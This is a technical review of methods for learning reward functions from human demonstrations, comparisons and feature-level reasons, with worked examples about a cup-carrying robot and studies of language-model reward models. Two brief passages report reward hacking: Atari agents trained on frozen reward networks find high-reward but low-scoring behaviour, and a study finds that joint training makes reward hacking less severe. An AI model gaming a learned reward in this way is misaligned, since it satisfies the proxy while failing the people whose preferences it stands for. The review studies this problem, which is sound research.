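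The IRL robot often did not try to reach the goal. It had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, which did little harm in the training layout but kept the arm away from the goal when the block was closer. The researchers had chosen the numbers of demonstrations and comparisons so that simulated people would teach the robot roughly equally well with either method. The gap therefore suggests that real people steered worse than the simulation assumed, and several participants said they struggled to control the arm. But nobody trained the robot with comparisons alone, so the study does not show how much the single demonstration contributed.

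### Demonstrations that show where to look

DemPref needs a short list of features, whereas *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined demonstrations and comparisons to train a neural network that predicts reward from the screen. The agent first learned to copy an expert's recorded games. It then played by itself, and an annotator compared pairs of clips of its play, with each clip less than two seconds long. The reward network learned from these answers using the Bradley-Terry model, and the agent trained on the predicted reward. The cycle then repeated with new clips from the improved agent.

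In the basic version, the demonstrations train the agent and affect the reward network only indirectly, by changing which clips the annotator sees. This matters in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent that moves at random almost never scores. All its clips look equally bad, so comparing them gives the network very little information. With comparisons alone, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Q\*bert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

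With about 1,000 comparisons, the agent beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and reached superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro, which it could not have done by copying the expert. Most of these comparisons came from a program with access to the true score. When human contractors made the comparisons, the results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

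A second version also trains the reward network on the demonstrations. It pairs clips from the expert with clips from the agent's early play and automatically labels the expert's clip as better. These labels helped in three games where scoring requires a lot of exploration. In Breakout they hurt, because they favoured the expert's style and the expert never used the best strategy, which is to send the ball behind the wall of bricks.

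Demonstrations and comparisons each hurt the agent's performance in at least one game. In Enduro, which the expert played rather badly, the agent did better without demonstrations. In Private Eye, adding comparisons made the agent much worse than pure imitation unless the automatic labels were also present.

Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when the comparisons stop, by freezing reward networks from successful runs and training new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found behaviour that earned high reward from the network but scored badly in the game. While the comparisons continued, the annotator could judge such behaviour worse as soon as it appeared, and the researchers saw no lasting failures of this kind.

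### Ranking demonstrations above whatever the robot has tried

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, train one reward network on both sources at the same time. (This is Jason Brown, whereas Daniel Brown led the work on T-REX.) Their method, LEOPARD, starts from reward-rational choice and replaces the part that neural networks can't handle, the sum over every possible trajectory. LEOPARD assumes only that a good demonstration is better than anything the agent has done so far. It can also use bad demonstrations, which it places below the agent's behaviour, and rankings among the demonstrations. The loss is

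Loss = −Σ log [ exp(β·R(ξ)) / (exp(β·R(ξ)) + Σ exp(β·R(ξ′))) ] + smoothness penalty

The outer sum covers every trajectory ξ that the feedback places above at least one other, and the inner sum covers every ξ′ below it. For a single comparison, the bracket is the Bradley-Terry formula. The smoothness penalty discourages jumps in reward from one step to the next, which makes the reward easier for the agent to learn from.

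If the total loss is below log 2, or about 0.69, the reward agrees with the feedback. No term can be negative, so each term is also below log 2 and each bracket is above one half. This is only possible if ξ has a higher reward than every trajectory ranked below it. If the feedback is contradictory, the loss can't get this low.

The replacement has a side effect in the cup example. Suppose the robot has so far tried only the two paths close to the laptop, (0,0) and (1,0), and the person demonstrates (1,1). The bracket is 0.468 under A, 0.665 under B (both features) and 0.787 under C. C is now well ahead of A, although the same demonstration left them tied when the sum covered all four paths. C's lead comes from the robot's limited experience rather than the person's preferences, and the tie returns once the robot also tries (0,1). LEOPARD retrains its reward network after each round of practice,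 so such errors can fade as the agent explores, but they could persist if it explores little.

The researchers tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks, with 16 runs each and simulated feedback. They compared it with a common two-stage method, which first trains a reward network on demonstrations by maximum-entropy IRL and then fine-tunes it on comparisons. With equal shares of demonstrations and comparisons, LEOPARD scored 5,650 on the walking task Half Cheetah and 2,630 on Ant. The two-stage method scored 1,540 and −766 at its best settings. On Ant, the first stage alone had scored 1,780 with twice as many demonstrations. Having fewer demonstrations may explain some of the drop to −766, but the result fits the researchers' concern that a network can forget what it learned from demonstrations while it trains on comparisons.

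A second experiment varied the proportions of the different kinds of feedback. The table gives average final scores.

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
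| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Combining comparisons with good demonstrations ranked first on one of the four tasks and never lower than third, so it is a safe choice when nobody knows which source will work best. The case for combining them is otherwise modest. Good demonstrations alone did better on two tasks, and the combination's lead on Half Cheetah could be due to chance. Bad demonstrations helped only on Cliff Walking, where the worst mistake is obvious and an example of it is useful. The Cliff Walking averages leave out a few disastrous runs, including two of the 16 for the combination.

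### Six kinds of feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments: six walking or swimming robots, one robot arm and three driving tasks. The simulated person could

- rate a short stretch of behaviour from 1 to 10
- compare two stretches
- demonstrate good behaviour
- correct a stretch by providing a better version
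- describe a group of similar situations by giving it a score
- compare two such groups.

For each kind of feedback, they trained a separate reward network on 10,000 examples and then trained agents on its predictions. Descriptions and comparisons of groups generally gave the best results, although demonstrations worked best for the swimming robot. Ordinary comparisons, which are the usual choice in practice, were often no better than the alternatives.

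Descriptions succeeded in large part because of how the researchers simulated them. A program sorted all the recorded states and actions into 10,000 groups and gave the network the average true reward of each, which is close to giving it the reward function itself. A person would have to understand what each of the 10,000 groups had in common and put a number on it. Metz and colleagues accept that descriptions would be difficult to collect from people.

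The researchers then added random errors to the rewards used to generate the feedback, and directly to the states and actions in the demonstrations. Descriptions were the most robust to these errors. Reward networks trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward. Those trained on demonstrations agreed with it less to begin with, but errors affected them less. Agents sometimes performed better with moderate errors, especially in the corrections. The researchers suggest that the errors keep the network from giving too much weight to small differences within pairs that are almost equal.

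How closely a learned reward matched the true reward did not reliably predict how well an agent would perform. On the Humanoid robot, agents came close to expert performance with rewards that matched the true one only loosely, whereas on Ant, rewards that matched it closely produced mediocre agents. A learned reward can be wrong in many situations without doing harm if the agent rarely encounters them, but even a small error can hurt performance if the agent learns to seek out the situations where it occurs.

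Metz and colleagues combined the six kinds of feedback by averaging the predictions of the six networks. On Half Cheetah, the average did as well as the best single kind. On Walker2d, another walking robot, it did no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse. Giving more weight to networks with lower estimated uncertainty did not reliably help, possibly because the uncertainty estimates were inaccurate. In an earlier and simpler test on Half Cheetah, every pair of feedback types that left out corrections did better than either type alone. Corrections were the weakest type in that test, and including them lowered the combinations' performance.

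Averaging rewards is a weaker way to combine sources than multiplying likelihoods. At the cup robot's desk, the demonstration of (1,1) alone gives an average weight of 1 on laptop distance, because it can't separate A from C. The comparison alone gives 1.51. Averaging the two lowers the estimate to 1.25, even though the demonstration provides no evidence for choosing between A and C. The joint formula gives 1.47. When a source can't distinguish two rewards, it multiplies both by the same number, so it doesn't change their relative probability under the other source.

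### How much each source should count

The joint formula weights each source by its rationality coefficient. Suppose the person has weights C but steers badly and demonstrates (1,0) by mistake. When the robot asks, they correctly say they prefer (0,1) to (1,0). The table shows the robot's beliefs for two values of the demonstration coefficient β₁, with β₂ = 1 and a uniform prior.

| Mistaken demonstrations | β₁ | A (speed) | B (both) | C (distance) |
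|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.258 | 0.484 | 0.258 |
| One | 0.2 | 0.106 | 0.368 | 0.526 |
| Three | 1 | 0.719 | 0.268 | 0.013 |
| Three | 0.2 | 0.179 | 0.424 | 0.398 |

With β₁ at 1, one mistaken demonstration exactly cancels the comparison's evidence about A and C, and three outweigh it. After three mistakes, the robot would take the fast path past the laptop at the cluttered desk, where the only options are (1,0) and (0,1), with a regret of 2. With β₁ at 0.2, it would take the slow path even after three mistakes.

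A low coefficient slows the damage from poor demonstrations but doesn't prevent it, because their evidence keeps adding up. In most of their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons, so a unit of reward counted 50 times as much in a comparison as in a demonstration. Three poor demonstrations of the Fetch task still produced worse results than one. If the same awkward controls spoil every demonstration, the mistakes are not independent, but the formula adds them up as if they were.

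A low coefficient also makes the robot underuse good demonstrations. If the person had shown (0,1) on purpose, a robot with β₁ = 0.2 would learn much less from it than it should.

LEOPARD sets the balance largely by quantity. It first scales the loss from each source to a similar size, then weights it roughly by how much behaviour the source covers, with a limit on the agent's own trajectories because they are so plentiful. The researchers reason that with 1,000 comparisons and one demonstration, a designer would probably care more about fitting the comparisons. This is sensible if all the data is equally good, but otherwise many careless answers would outweigh a few careful ones unless the designer also lowers the coefficient for the careless answers.

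The robot can also learn a coefficient from the data. Bıyık and colleagues describe how to do this for comparisons by keeping a joint belief about the weights and the coefficient. Someone who often contradicts themselves would then get a low coefficient. This works less well for demonstrations spoiled by a consistent habit, because they agree with one another and look reliable. A conflict with the comparisons would show that something is wrong, but not which source to believe.

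A single coefficient per source also can't represent someone who controls the speed carefully but forgets about the laptop. Lowering β₁ to discount what they show about the laptop also discounts their good evidence about speed.

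## Asking which features explain a preference

The cup robot learned nothing from a comparison between the fast path clear of the laptop, (1,1), and the slow path close to it, (0,0), because people who care only about speed (A), only about laptop distance (C) or about both (B) are equally likely to prefer (1,1). But they would give different reasons, so the robot can still learn from this pair if it asks why.

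### Naming the feature that mattered most

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, have the robot ask two questions about every pair of trajectories. The person picks the better trajectory, then says which feature is most responsible for the difference in their preference, choosing from a list of the features in the robot's reward function. The model of this second answer is another noisy choice:

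P(feature j | w) = exp(β₃·wⱼ·|Δⱼ|) / Σ exp(β₃·wᵢ·|Δᵢ|)

Δⱼ is the difference in feature j between the two trajectories, wⱼ is that feature's weight, and β₃ is a rationality coefficient for feature answers. The sum covers every feature on the list. People are likely to name a feature if it has a large weight and differs a lot between the two trajectories. If both trajectories stay equally far from the laptop, Δ is 0 for laptop distance, and even someone who worries about the laptop has no reason to mention it.

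In the comparison of (1,1) with (0,0), both features differ by 1. With β₃ = 1, the probability that the person answers "laptop distance" is e⁰ / (e² + e⁰) = 0.119 under A, 0.5 under B and 0.881 under C. After one demonstration of (1,1), the robot's beliefs in A, B and C were 0.311, 0.378 and 0.311. The answer "laptop distance" changes them to 0.074, 0.378 and 0.548.

The robot reached the same beliefs earlier, when the person preferred the slow path clear of the laptop, (0,1), to the fast path close to it, (1,0). That comparison required two paths that trade speed against distance, whereas a feature question works even when one path is better in every way.

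Feature answers can also carry more information than comparisons. With seven features to choose from, an answer provides at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, while a comparison provides at most 1 bit. Feature answers are also much easier to give than the descriptive feedback of Metz and colleagues, which would have people score thousands of groups of situations.

### Counting the same reason twice

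Basu and colleagues combine the two answers by multiplying their probabilities, which treats the answers as independent once the weights are known. They call this a design choice. It lets the robot learn from someone who picks the worse trajectory by mistake but names the right feature.

The assumption makes the robot count evidence twice when the choice already implies the reason. Suppose the robot shows (0,1) and (1,0), and the person prefers (0,1) because of laptop distance. Distance is the only advantage of (0,1), so hardly anyone who chose it would name speed. The reason adds almost no information to the choice, but the robot multiplies in the same three probabilities a second time, and its belief in C rises from 0.548 to 0.710.

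Basu and colleagues mention an alternative in which people can only name features that favour the trajectory they chose. This would remove most of the double counting. There is little double counting when (1,1) is compared with (0,0), because both features favour (1,1) and the choice alone doesn't show which one explains it.

### Features that people dislike

The published formula has a different problem with negative weights, because it takes the absolute value of the feature difference but keeps the sign of the weight. If a person strongly dislikes a feature, wⱼ·|Δⱼ| is a large negative number, so the formula makes that feature the least likely answer, even though it may be the main reason for the preference.

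Suppose an engineer replaces laptop distance with laptop closeness, which is 1 when the cup passes close to the laptop and 0 otherwise. The weights for speed and closeness become (2,0) for A, (1,−1) for B and (0,−2) for C. Each candidate prefers the same paths as before. But the probability of naming the laptop feature is now 0.119 under all three, so the answer that separated A from C no longer changes the robot's belief.

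Putting the absolute value around the whole product, |wⱼ·Δⱼ|, fixes this and restores the probabilities of 0.119, 0.5 and 0.881. Basu and colleagues do this in their formula for estimating the rationality coefficient. More is usually better for most of their driving features, such as distance from other cars, which limits the harm. Speed is an exception, since a nervous passenger may want less of it.

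With the corrected formula, a feature answer doesn't indicate the direction of the preference, because someone who wanted the coffee near the laptop would also name the laptop. The direction comes from the comparison, since that person would probably prefer (0,0) to (1,1).

### Teaching a car how to drive

Basu and colleagues tested the method on driving style. The reward had seven features, including speed, distance from other cars and closeness to the centre of the lane. The robot chose its questions from a pool of 7,000 by volume removal.

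The researchers first simulated people who never made mistakes, using 20 different sets of true weights and up to 40 questions for each. Asking for both a choice and a reason worked better than asking for a choice alone on all four measures, including regret. The difference was clearest in the probability the robot gave to the true weights.

In a small pilot with real people, Basu and colleagues unexpectedly found that participants compared trajectories more reliably when they also answered a feature question. The estimated rationality coefficient was 5.65 with the feature question and 1.6 without it. For a reward difference of 0.5, a person would choose the better trajectory 94% of the time instead of 69%. Having to give a reason may make people look more carefully. Basu and colleagues also point out that their algorithm tends to pick pairs that differ in only a few features, which are easier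 to compare. Their next simulations used separate noise levels for the two methods, so the advantage they found for feature queries may not come entirely from the feature answers.

In the main study, ten students answered 20 queries with each method, then compared the two learned driving styles in ten new situations. They chose the style learned from the richer queries 74% of the time and rated it higher on safety, efficiency and whether they would like to ride in the car. This is encouraging for such a small study, but each rich query contains two questions, so that method received up to 40 answers per person while the other received 20. The study shows that asking for a reason helps when someone is already looking at a pair, but not that it helps more than asking for a second comparison.

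### "I don't know" as an answer

Some people can't say which feature mattered most. Basu and colleagues let simulated people skip the feature question when all the features were almost equally likely to be the answer. After a skip, the robot updated its belief using only the comparison.

Letting people skip questions helped. After 40 queries, the robot gave weights close to the true ones a total probability of 0.8, compared with 0.6 when people had to answer every time. The researchers then let the robot predict when people would skip, so that it could avoid questions they couldn't answer. This should have helped further, but the total probability fell to 0.23, about as low as when the robot asked no feature questions.

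They suspect that the more accurate model of people works badly with volume removal. That is plausible, since volume removal can score useless questions highly. They mention information gain as an alternative, which might avoid the problem, but did not test it. These figures come from a single set of true weights, so the size of the effect could differ with other weights.

The robot also wastes some evidence when it ignores a skip. At the roomy desk, someone who can't say whether speed or distance made (1,1) better probably values both, so "I don't know" should raise the probability of B.

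### A preference for every feature

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask for more detail. Their main example is a person choosing mushrooms. The person says which of two mushrooms is better, then which has the better colour, the better shape and so on through all the features. Each answer follows the Bradley-Terry model, applied either to the whole reward or to the part that comes from one feature. The training loss combines the two kinds:

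Loss = (1 − λ) · loss on whole comparisons + λ · loss on feature comparisons

The number λ sets the balance, and 0.5 worked best in their tests.

These extra answers show which value of each feature the person likes, but give little information about how much each feature matters. Suppose the cup robot asks about speed and distance separately, and the person prefers fast to slow and far to near. The probability of this pair of answers is 0.881 × 0.5 = 0.440 under A, 0.731 × 0.731 = 0.534 under B and 0.440 under C. A demonstration of (1,1) has the same three probabilities, so A and C would stay tied.

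Peng and colleagues ask people to choose between two options and to describe, in their own words, which features mattered to their choice. They assume that any feature a person leaves out was irrelevant. The algorithm then makes new comparisons by swapping the values of the omitted features between the two options and keeping the person's original choice.

### Working through a swap

In the paper's example, a person prefers option (0,1) to option (10,2) and says the first feature, which might be the amount of poison in a mushroom, was the important one. The algorithm swaps the second values and adds a new comparison, in which the person prefers (0,2) to (10,1).

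With weights w₁ and w₂, the two comparisons require:

- original: −10w₁ − w₂ > 0
- swapped: −10w₁ + w₂ > 0

The original comparison alone also fits weights of 1 and −20, which describe someone who likes poison but dislikes the second feature even more. The swapped comparison rules out these weights. Adding the two inequalities shows that w₁ must be negative, and together the inequalities limit the size of w₂ to less than ten times that of w₁.

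Training constrains the weights more than the inequalities do. For any given w₁, the combined Bradley-Terry loss on the two comparisons is lowest when w₂ is zero. The swap therefore pulls the weight of an unmentioned feature towards zero, even though the person never said the feature didn't matter.

In the cup robot example, swapping leads to the same result as the method of Basu and colleagues. If the person prefers (1,1) to (0,0) and mentions only laptop distance, swapping the speeds gives a preference for (0,1) over (1,0), the same comparison that put C ahead of A before.

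With more features, one remark can produce many comparisons. If two mushrooms differ in all six features and the person mentions one, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways to swap some or all of the other five. This is very efficient if the person mentioned every feature that mattered, but a single omission can lead the algorithm to label many comparisons wrongly.

### Mushrooms, flights and 36 people

Peng and colleagues first simulated people who answered perfectly. The mushrooms had six features with three possible values each, and the true reward depended on one, three or all six of them. The full method, with feature preferences and swaps, needed the fewest examples to find a good reward. Using only one of the two additions took somewhat more examples, and plain comparisons took the most. The advantage was largest when few features mattered, as one would expect, since there are more irrelevant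 features to swap.

The second task used people's real descriptions of what they wanted from a flight, such as a particular airline or fewer stops, collected by an earlier project. Peng and colleagues took 20 reward functions with their descriptions and had GPT-4 mark which of eight features each description mentioned. The full method again learned faster than one using plain comparisons, even though the descriptions were messy.

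They then recruited 36 people online for the mushroom task, 12 for each of three kinds of query. One group only compared mushrooms, one also gave a preference for every feature, and one did both and also described the important features. The full method again learned the most accurate rewards. But the researchers had given participants reward functions and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score, so the participants weren't expressing their own tastes. Someone who has the weights can easily see which features don't affect the score, so leaving a feature out is a far more reliable sign that it doesn't matter than it would be in ordinary life.

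The group that described features did not report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than the group that only made comparisons. Peng and colleagues conclude that the richer questions don't add much work. With 12 people per group, however, a test like this has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, which is a large effect, and would miss a difference half that size about two times in three. A very large increase in effort is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

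The group that gave feature preferences without descriptions reported more frustration and took longer. This is odd because the people who wrote descriptions answered all the same questions and one more. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing important features comes more naturally than giving feedback on all of them, but chance differences between the groups are at least as likely an explanation.

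### From single choices to trajectories

Peng and colleagues work in a setting with no sequential decisions. Choosing a mushroom doesn't affect which mushrooms are available later, and any combination of features can exist. A robot's earlier movements generally do affect its later options, and some combinations of features are impossible. At the cluttered desk, no path is both fast and clear of the laptop, so swapping the speeds of (0,1) and (1,0) produces a path the robot can't follow. A linear reward can still score that path from its two feature values, but a neural network that takes positions and joint angles as input would need an actual trajectory.

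In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare two runs of a simulated off-road robot and tick reasons for their choice, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". A neural network learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. The researchers also tested regularisation that penalises large rewards and sudden changes in reward, and requires no human input. They then trained the robot on its ordinary task reward plus the learned reward, weighted by 0.1 or 0.2.

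| What trained the reward network | Success at 0.1 | Success at 0.2 | Annotators' preference at 0.1 | Annotators' preference at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices and regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons clearly improved on choices alone, especially in the blind judgements of three annotators. But regularisation without reasons did at least as well, and combining the two had mixed effects. With only 350 comparisons, overfitting may have been the main problem, and the reasons may have helped partly by reducing it.

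### When silence does not mean indifference

People often leave out features they care about. Suppose someone gives laptop distance a weight of 2, and speed and smoothness 1.5 each. They compare a path that is good on all three with one that is bad on all three, and mention only laptop distance because it matters most. Swapping the paths' values for speed or smoothness alone still gives a correct comparison. Swapping both wrongly implies that the person prefers a path with a reward of 2 to one with a reward of 3. Basu and colleagues' method carries less risk because it asks only for the most important feature and doesn't treat the rest as irrelevant.

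Someone may also not mention a feature because it was the same in both options. Peng and colleagues note that an omitted feature might be irrelevant in general, which would justify giving it any value in the new comparisons, or irrelevant only to this choice, which would justify only swapping the values the person saw. They use the second interpretation, which is more cautious. If both paths stay 30 centimetres from the laptop, swapping the distances changes nothing, so the robot draws no conclusion from the omission.

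Inattention is harder to deal with. A person may leave out the laptop because they never noticed it. Merker and colleagues also apply their separate rationality coefficients for each feature to comparisons, so a feature the person didn't notice can drop out of the calculation.

*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) suggests a milder interpretation of silence. A person watches a single trajectory and says how to change it, for example by moving further from the stove. The learner assumes that this remark would probably improve the trajectory more than others the person could have made. If the person doesn't mention speed, that implies only that speed was less urgent. They might care a great deal about speed but already be happy with it.

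### Reasons for preferring one text over another

Developers of language models also train reward functions on comparisons, usually between two answers to the same prompt. Asking why a person prefers one answer is difficult because text has no fixed list of features, and because swapping the tone or accuracy of two answers is much harder than swapping the colours of two mushrooms.

One solution is to have people score a few attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one network on both comparisons and attribute scores. The loss adds a Bradley-Terry term to the squared error in the predicted scores, much like the joint loss of Peng and colleagues. With 40,000 comparisons and a set of human attribute scores, the part of the network that predicts choices improved from 64.2% to 71.0%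 accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, and the part that predicts attributes improved from 55.8% to 65.4%.

Joint training also made reward hacking less severe. Zhang and colleagues selected answers that scored highly on the learned reward and checked them with a larger reward model. As they selected more strongly for the learned reward, the larger model's scores kept rising with joint training but eventually fell with comparisons alone. This is good evidence that joint training produces a more robust reward, although the check used another model rather than people. Good attribute scores from people are also scarce, because they take more work than choosing between answers.

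Written reasons avoid the need for a fixed list of features. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, study reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing between them. Because there are only two options, a model can choose correctly for a bad reason. This happened in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 44% of one smaller model's. Wang and colleagues therefore give the model extra reward during training when its choice is correct and its main criticisms match those a person wrote. The extra reward improved accuracy on all seven test sets. The paper reports that average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.8%, but its seven individual scores average only 63.4%, so the gain is closer to two percentage points than three.

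People can also mark the passages they dislike in an answer, as annotators do in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025). One way to use the marks is to rewrite only the first marked passage and train on the answer before and after the change. The two versions differ in just that passage, so the comparison shows what was wrong. The paper reports that marking passages takes slightly more effort than choosing between two answers.

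Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, come closest to swapping features in text. A language model lists the attributes that should matter for a question, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. They also pair existing answers with an unrelated question and label them as tied, which teaches the reward model to ignore differences in style. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained this way reached 85.5% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 79.1% for ordinary training and 83.5% for an earlier method of adding artificial examples. The rewriting is imperfect, since making an answer clearer may also make it longer. Because the attributes come from the language model, the method also doesn't reveal what any particular person cares about.

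Other researchers infer the reasons without asking. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), a language model guesses which of several qualities led an annotator to a choice. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses features learned in advance and estimates each person's weights from 15 ordinary comparisons. In a test, 28 volunteers preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's answers 67% of the time. When good features are already available, a few comparisons can be enough to personalise answers without asking for explanations.

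It still helps to know whether the reasons people give can be trusted. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find the main differences between pairs of answers, without showing it the annotators' explanations. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, the explanation matched at least one of the four differences the network found for that pair, compared with 33.3% for four features chosen at random from those absent from the pair. People's reasons therefore usually refer to something real in the answers, though a match does not prove that the feature caused the choice. Movva and colleagues note that many explanations are short or vague, and that people often find it hard to describe their own reasoning.

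In one dataset from the same study, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, even though three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability had little to do with the questions people had asked. A reward model trained only on the choices could learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, including in answers to someone who wants advice on it.

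## Features that demonstrations leave unclear and features the learner lacks

Feature questions work only if the robot has the right list of features and knows which to ask about. If the cup robot's list includes laptop distance but the demonstrations contain almost no information about it, the robot can direct the person's attention to that feature. If laptop distance is missing from the list, the robot can't ask about it until it has learned how to measure it.

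### Why indifference and inattention look alike

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues allow for uneven attention by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁·w₁·φ₁(ξ) + β₂·w₂·φ₂(ξ) + … + βₖ·wₖ·φₖ(ξ))

Each coefficient appears only in a product with its weight, so demonstrations can reveal the product but not the coefficient or weight separately. Suppose someone has weights of 1 for speed and 1 for laptop distance (candidate B) but forgets about the laptop. Their coefficients are 1 and 0, so the products are 1 and 0. The products are the same for someone who pays full attention but doesn't care about the laptop, because their weights are 1 and 0. Both people take each fast path 37% of the time and each slow path 13% of the time, so no number of demonstrations can tell them apart.

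With a single coefficient β, the robot can't distinguish doubled weights from a doubled β. This does little harm, because doubling every weight leaves the best path unchanged. Separate coefficients cause more trouble because they leave the ratio between the weights unknown, and that ratio determines which path the robot takes at the cluttered desk.

### Finding the neglected feature

Merker and colleagues used this model to build Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), which looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. If someone carries the cup past the laptop at distances of 38, 40 and 42 centimetres, the variance is 4, and they were probably controlling the distance. If the distances are 10, 30 and 50 centimetres, the variance is 400, and they probably weren't controlling it.

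What counts as a high variance depends on the feature, so ASQ needs something to compare it with. It works as follows:

1. A language model removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task.
2. A program simulates people who attend to every possible combination of features. It records how much each feature varies when the simulated person attends to it and when they ignore it.
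3. The robot measures each feature's variance in the real demonstrations.
4. For every possible set of neglected features, it multiplies the probabilities of the observed variances and the prior probability of that set. It then picks the most probable set.

There are two reasons to remove irrelevant features first. Four features give 16 possible sets, and eight give 256. Irrelevant features also vary a lot, so the variance test can't distinguish a person who forgot the laptop from one who doesn't care about it. ASQ therefore uses common-sense knowledge from the language model to remove most of the features the person doesn't care about before the robot asks any questions.

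The test can also miss a neglected feature. If the laptop sits in the same far corner during every demonstration, its distance from the cup may hardly vary, whether or not the person thinks about it. A person who habitually passes close to the laptop would also produce a low variance. Multiplying the probabilities also treats the variances as independent, although features often change together.

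### Asking for new demonstrations and reweighting the old ones

After ASQ selects a feature, the robot names it, for instance by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it.

The new demonstrations have the opposite weakness, because a person concentrating on the laptop may neglect everything else. ASQ therefore gives the two groups different coefficients. The feature neglected in the original demonstrations gets a low coefficient there, while the others get a high one. In the new demonstrations, that feature gets the high coefficient. ASQ then looks for the one set of weights that best explains both groups.

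Suppose a person with weights B first demonstrates two fast paths: (1,1), which stays clear of the laptop, and (1,0), which does not. The robot then asks about laptop distance, and the person twice demonstrates (0,1), a slow path that stays clear of the laptop. The table compares ordinary IRL with an ASQ-style estimate that uses coefficients of 1 and 0, both starting from a uniform prior.

| Demonstrations | Method | A (speed) | B (both) | C (distance) |
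|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two | Ordinary | 0.596 | 0.323 | 0.081 |
| First two | Reweighted | 0.497 | 0.343 | 0.160 |
| All four | Ordinary | 0.070 | 0.413 | 0.517 |
| All four | Reweighted | 0.288 | 0.424 | 0.288 |

Ordinary IRL first ranks A highest because the person forgot the laptop, then ranks C highest because the person did as the robot asked and stopped thinking about speed. The reweighted estimate uses only the first pair as evidence about speed and only the second as evidence about distance, and it ranks B highest at the end.

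### The simulated arm and the 12-person study

Merker and colleagues tested ASQ on a simulated Jaco arm carrying a coffee cup. The reward had four features: distance from a laptop, distance from a person, height above the table and how upright the cup was. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of these features, then up to five more on request. The researchers scored a learned reward by averaging the true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest.

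When the simulated person had ignored the laptop, the human or the cup's angle, ASQ improved the learned reward faster than requests about random features did, and its final reward was better. It did nearly as well as a version that was told which feature the person had ignored. When the neglected feature was table height, the reward was good from the start, because paths that did well on the other three features also tended to do well on height. ASQ also outperformed random requests when two features were neglected, by an amount that depended on the pair. It matched or beat them after the researchers added four irrelevant objects, including an apple and a fork.

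These simulations favour ASQ because the simulated people either attended to a feature or ignored it completely, as the method assumes. The researchers therefore also ran a study in which 12 people guided a real Franka arm by hand. Each person taught the robot under three conditions, in which it asked for demonstrations without guidance, first showed the path it currently rated best, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The neglected feature was distance from a person in one task and distance from the laptop in the other, and people gave three demonstrations for each task.

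The researchers combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured the change in reward, normalised using the range of true rewards across the test trajectories. Reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its path. The difference is statistically significant, but the 0.021 gain is small.

Most of it also seems to come from the reweighting. In the main comparison, only the demonstrations that followed an explanation received the special coefficients, because only the explanation gave the robot grounds to assume what people were focusing on. Without those coefficients, the same demonstrations lowered the reward by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When the researchers reweighted the demonstrations in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

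The explanation changed how people taught. They mostly reported emphasising the feature the robot had named, whereas people who had watched the robot's path often misidentified the problem. But the request was ambiguous. Some people took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer than before, while others moved as far away as they could. The spread of laptop distances between participants was 0.137 after the explanation, compared with 0.062 without guidance. Asking "how close is too close?" might have worked better.

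The robot in the study always named the correct feature, so the study didn't test how well ASQ detects neglect in real people. The researchers also told participants all four objectives beforehand, including staying away from electronics and people, and repeated them before each condition. No participant was supposed to be indifferent to the laptop, so the study couldn't show whether the request separates indifference from inattention, which was the original problem. Merker and colleagues suggest asking whether a feature matters before collecting demonstrations.

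Explanations didn't significantly reduce workload. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot's path and two preferred no guidance. One person who liked the robot's path said it was easier to make a small change to an existing trajectory.

### Directing comparisons at the same gap

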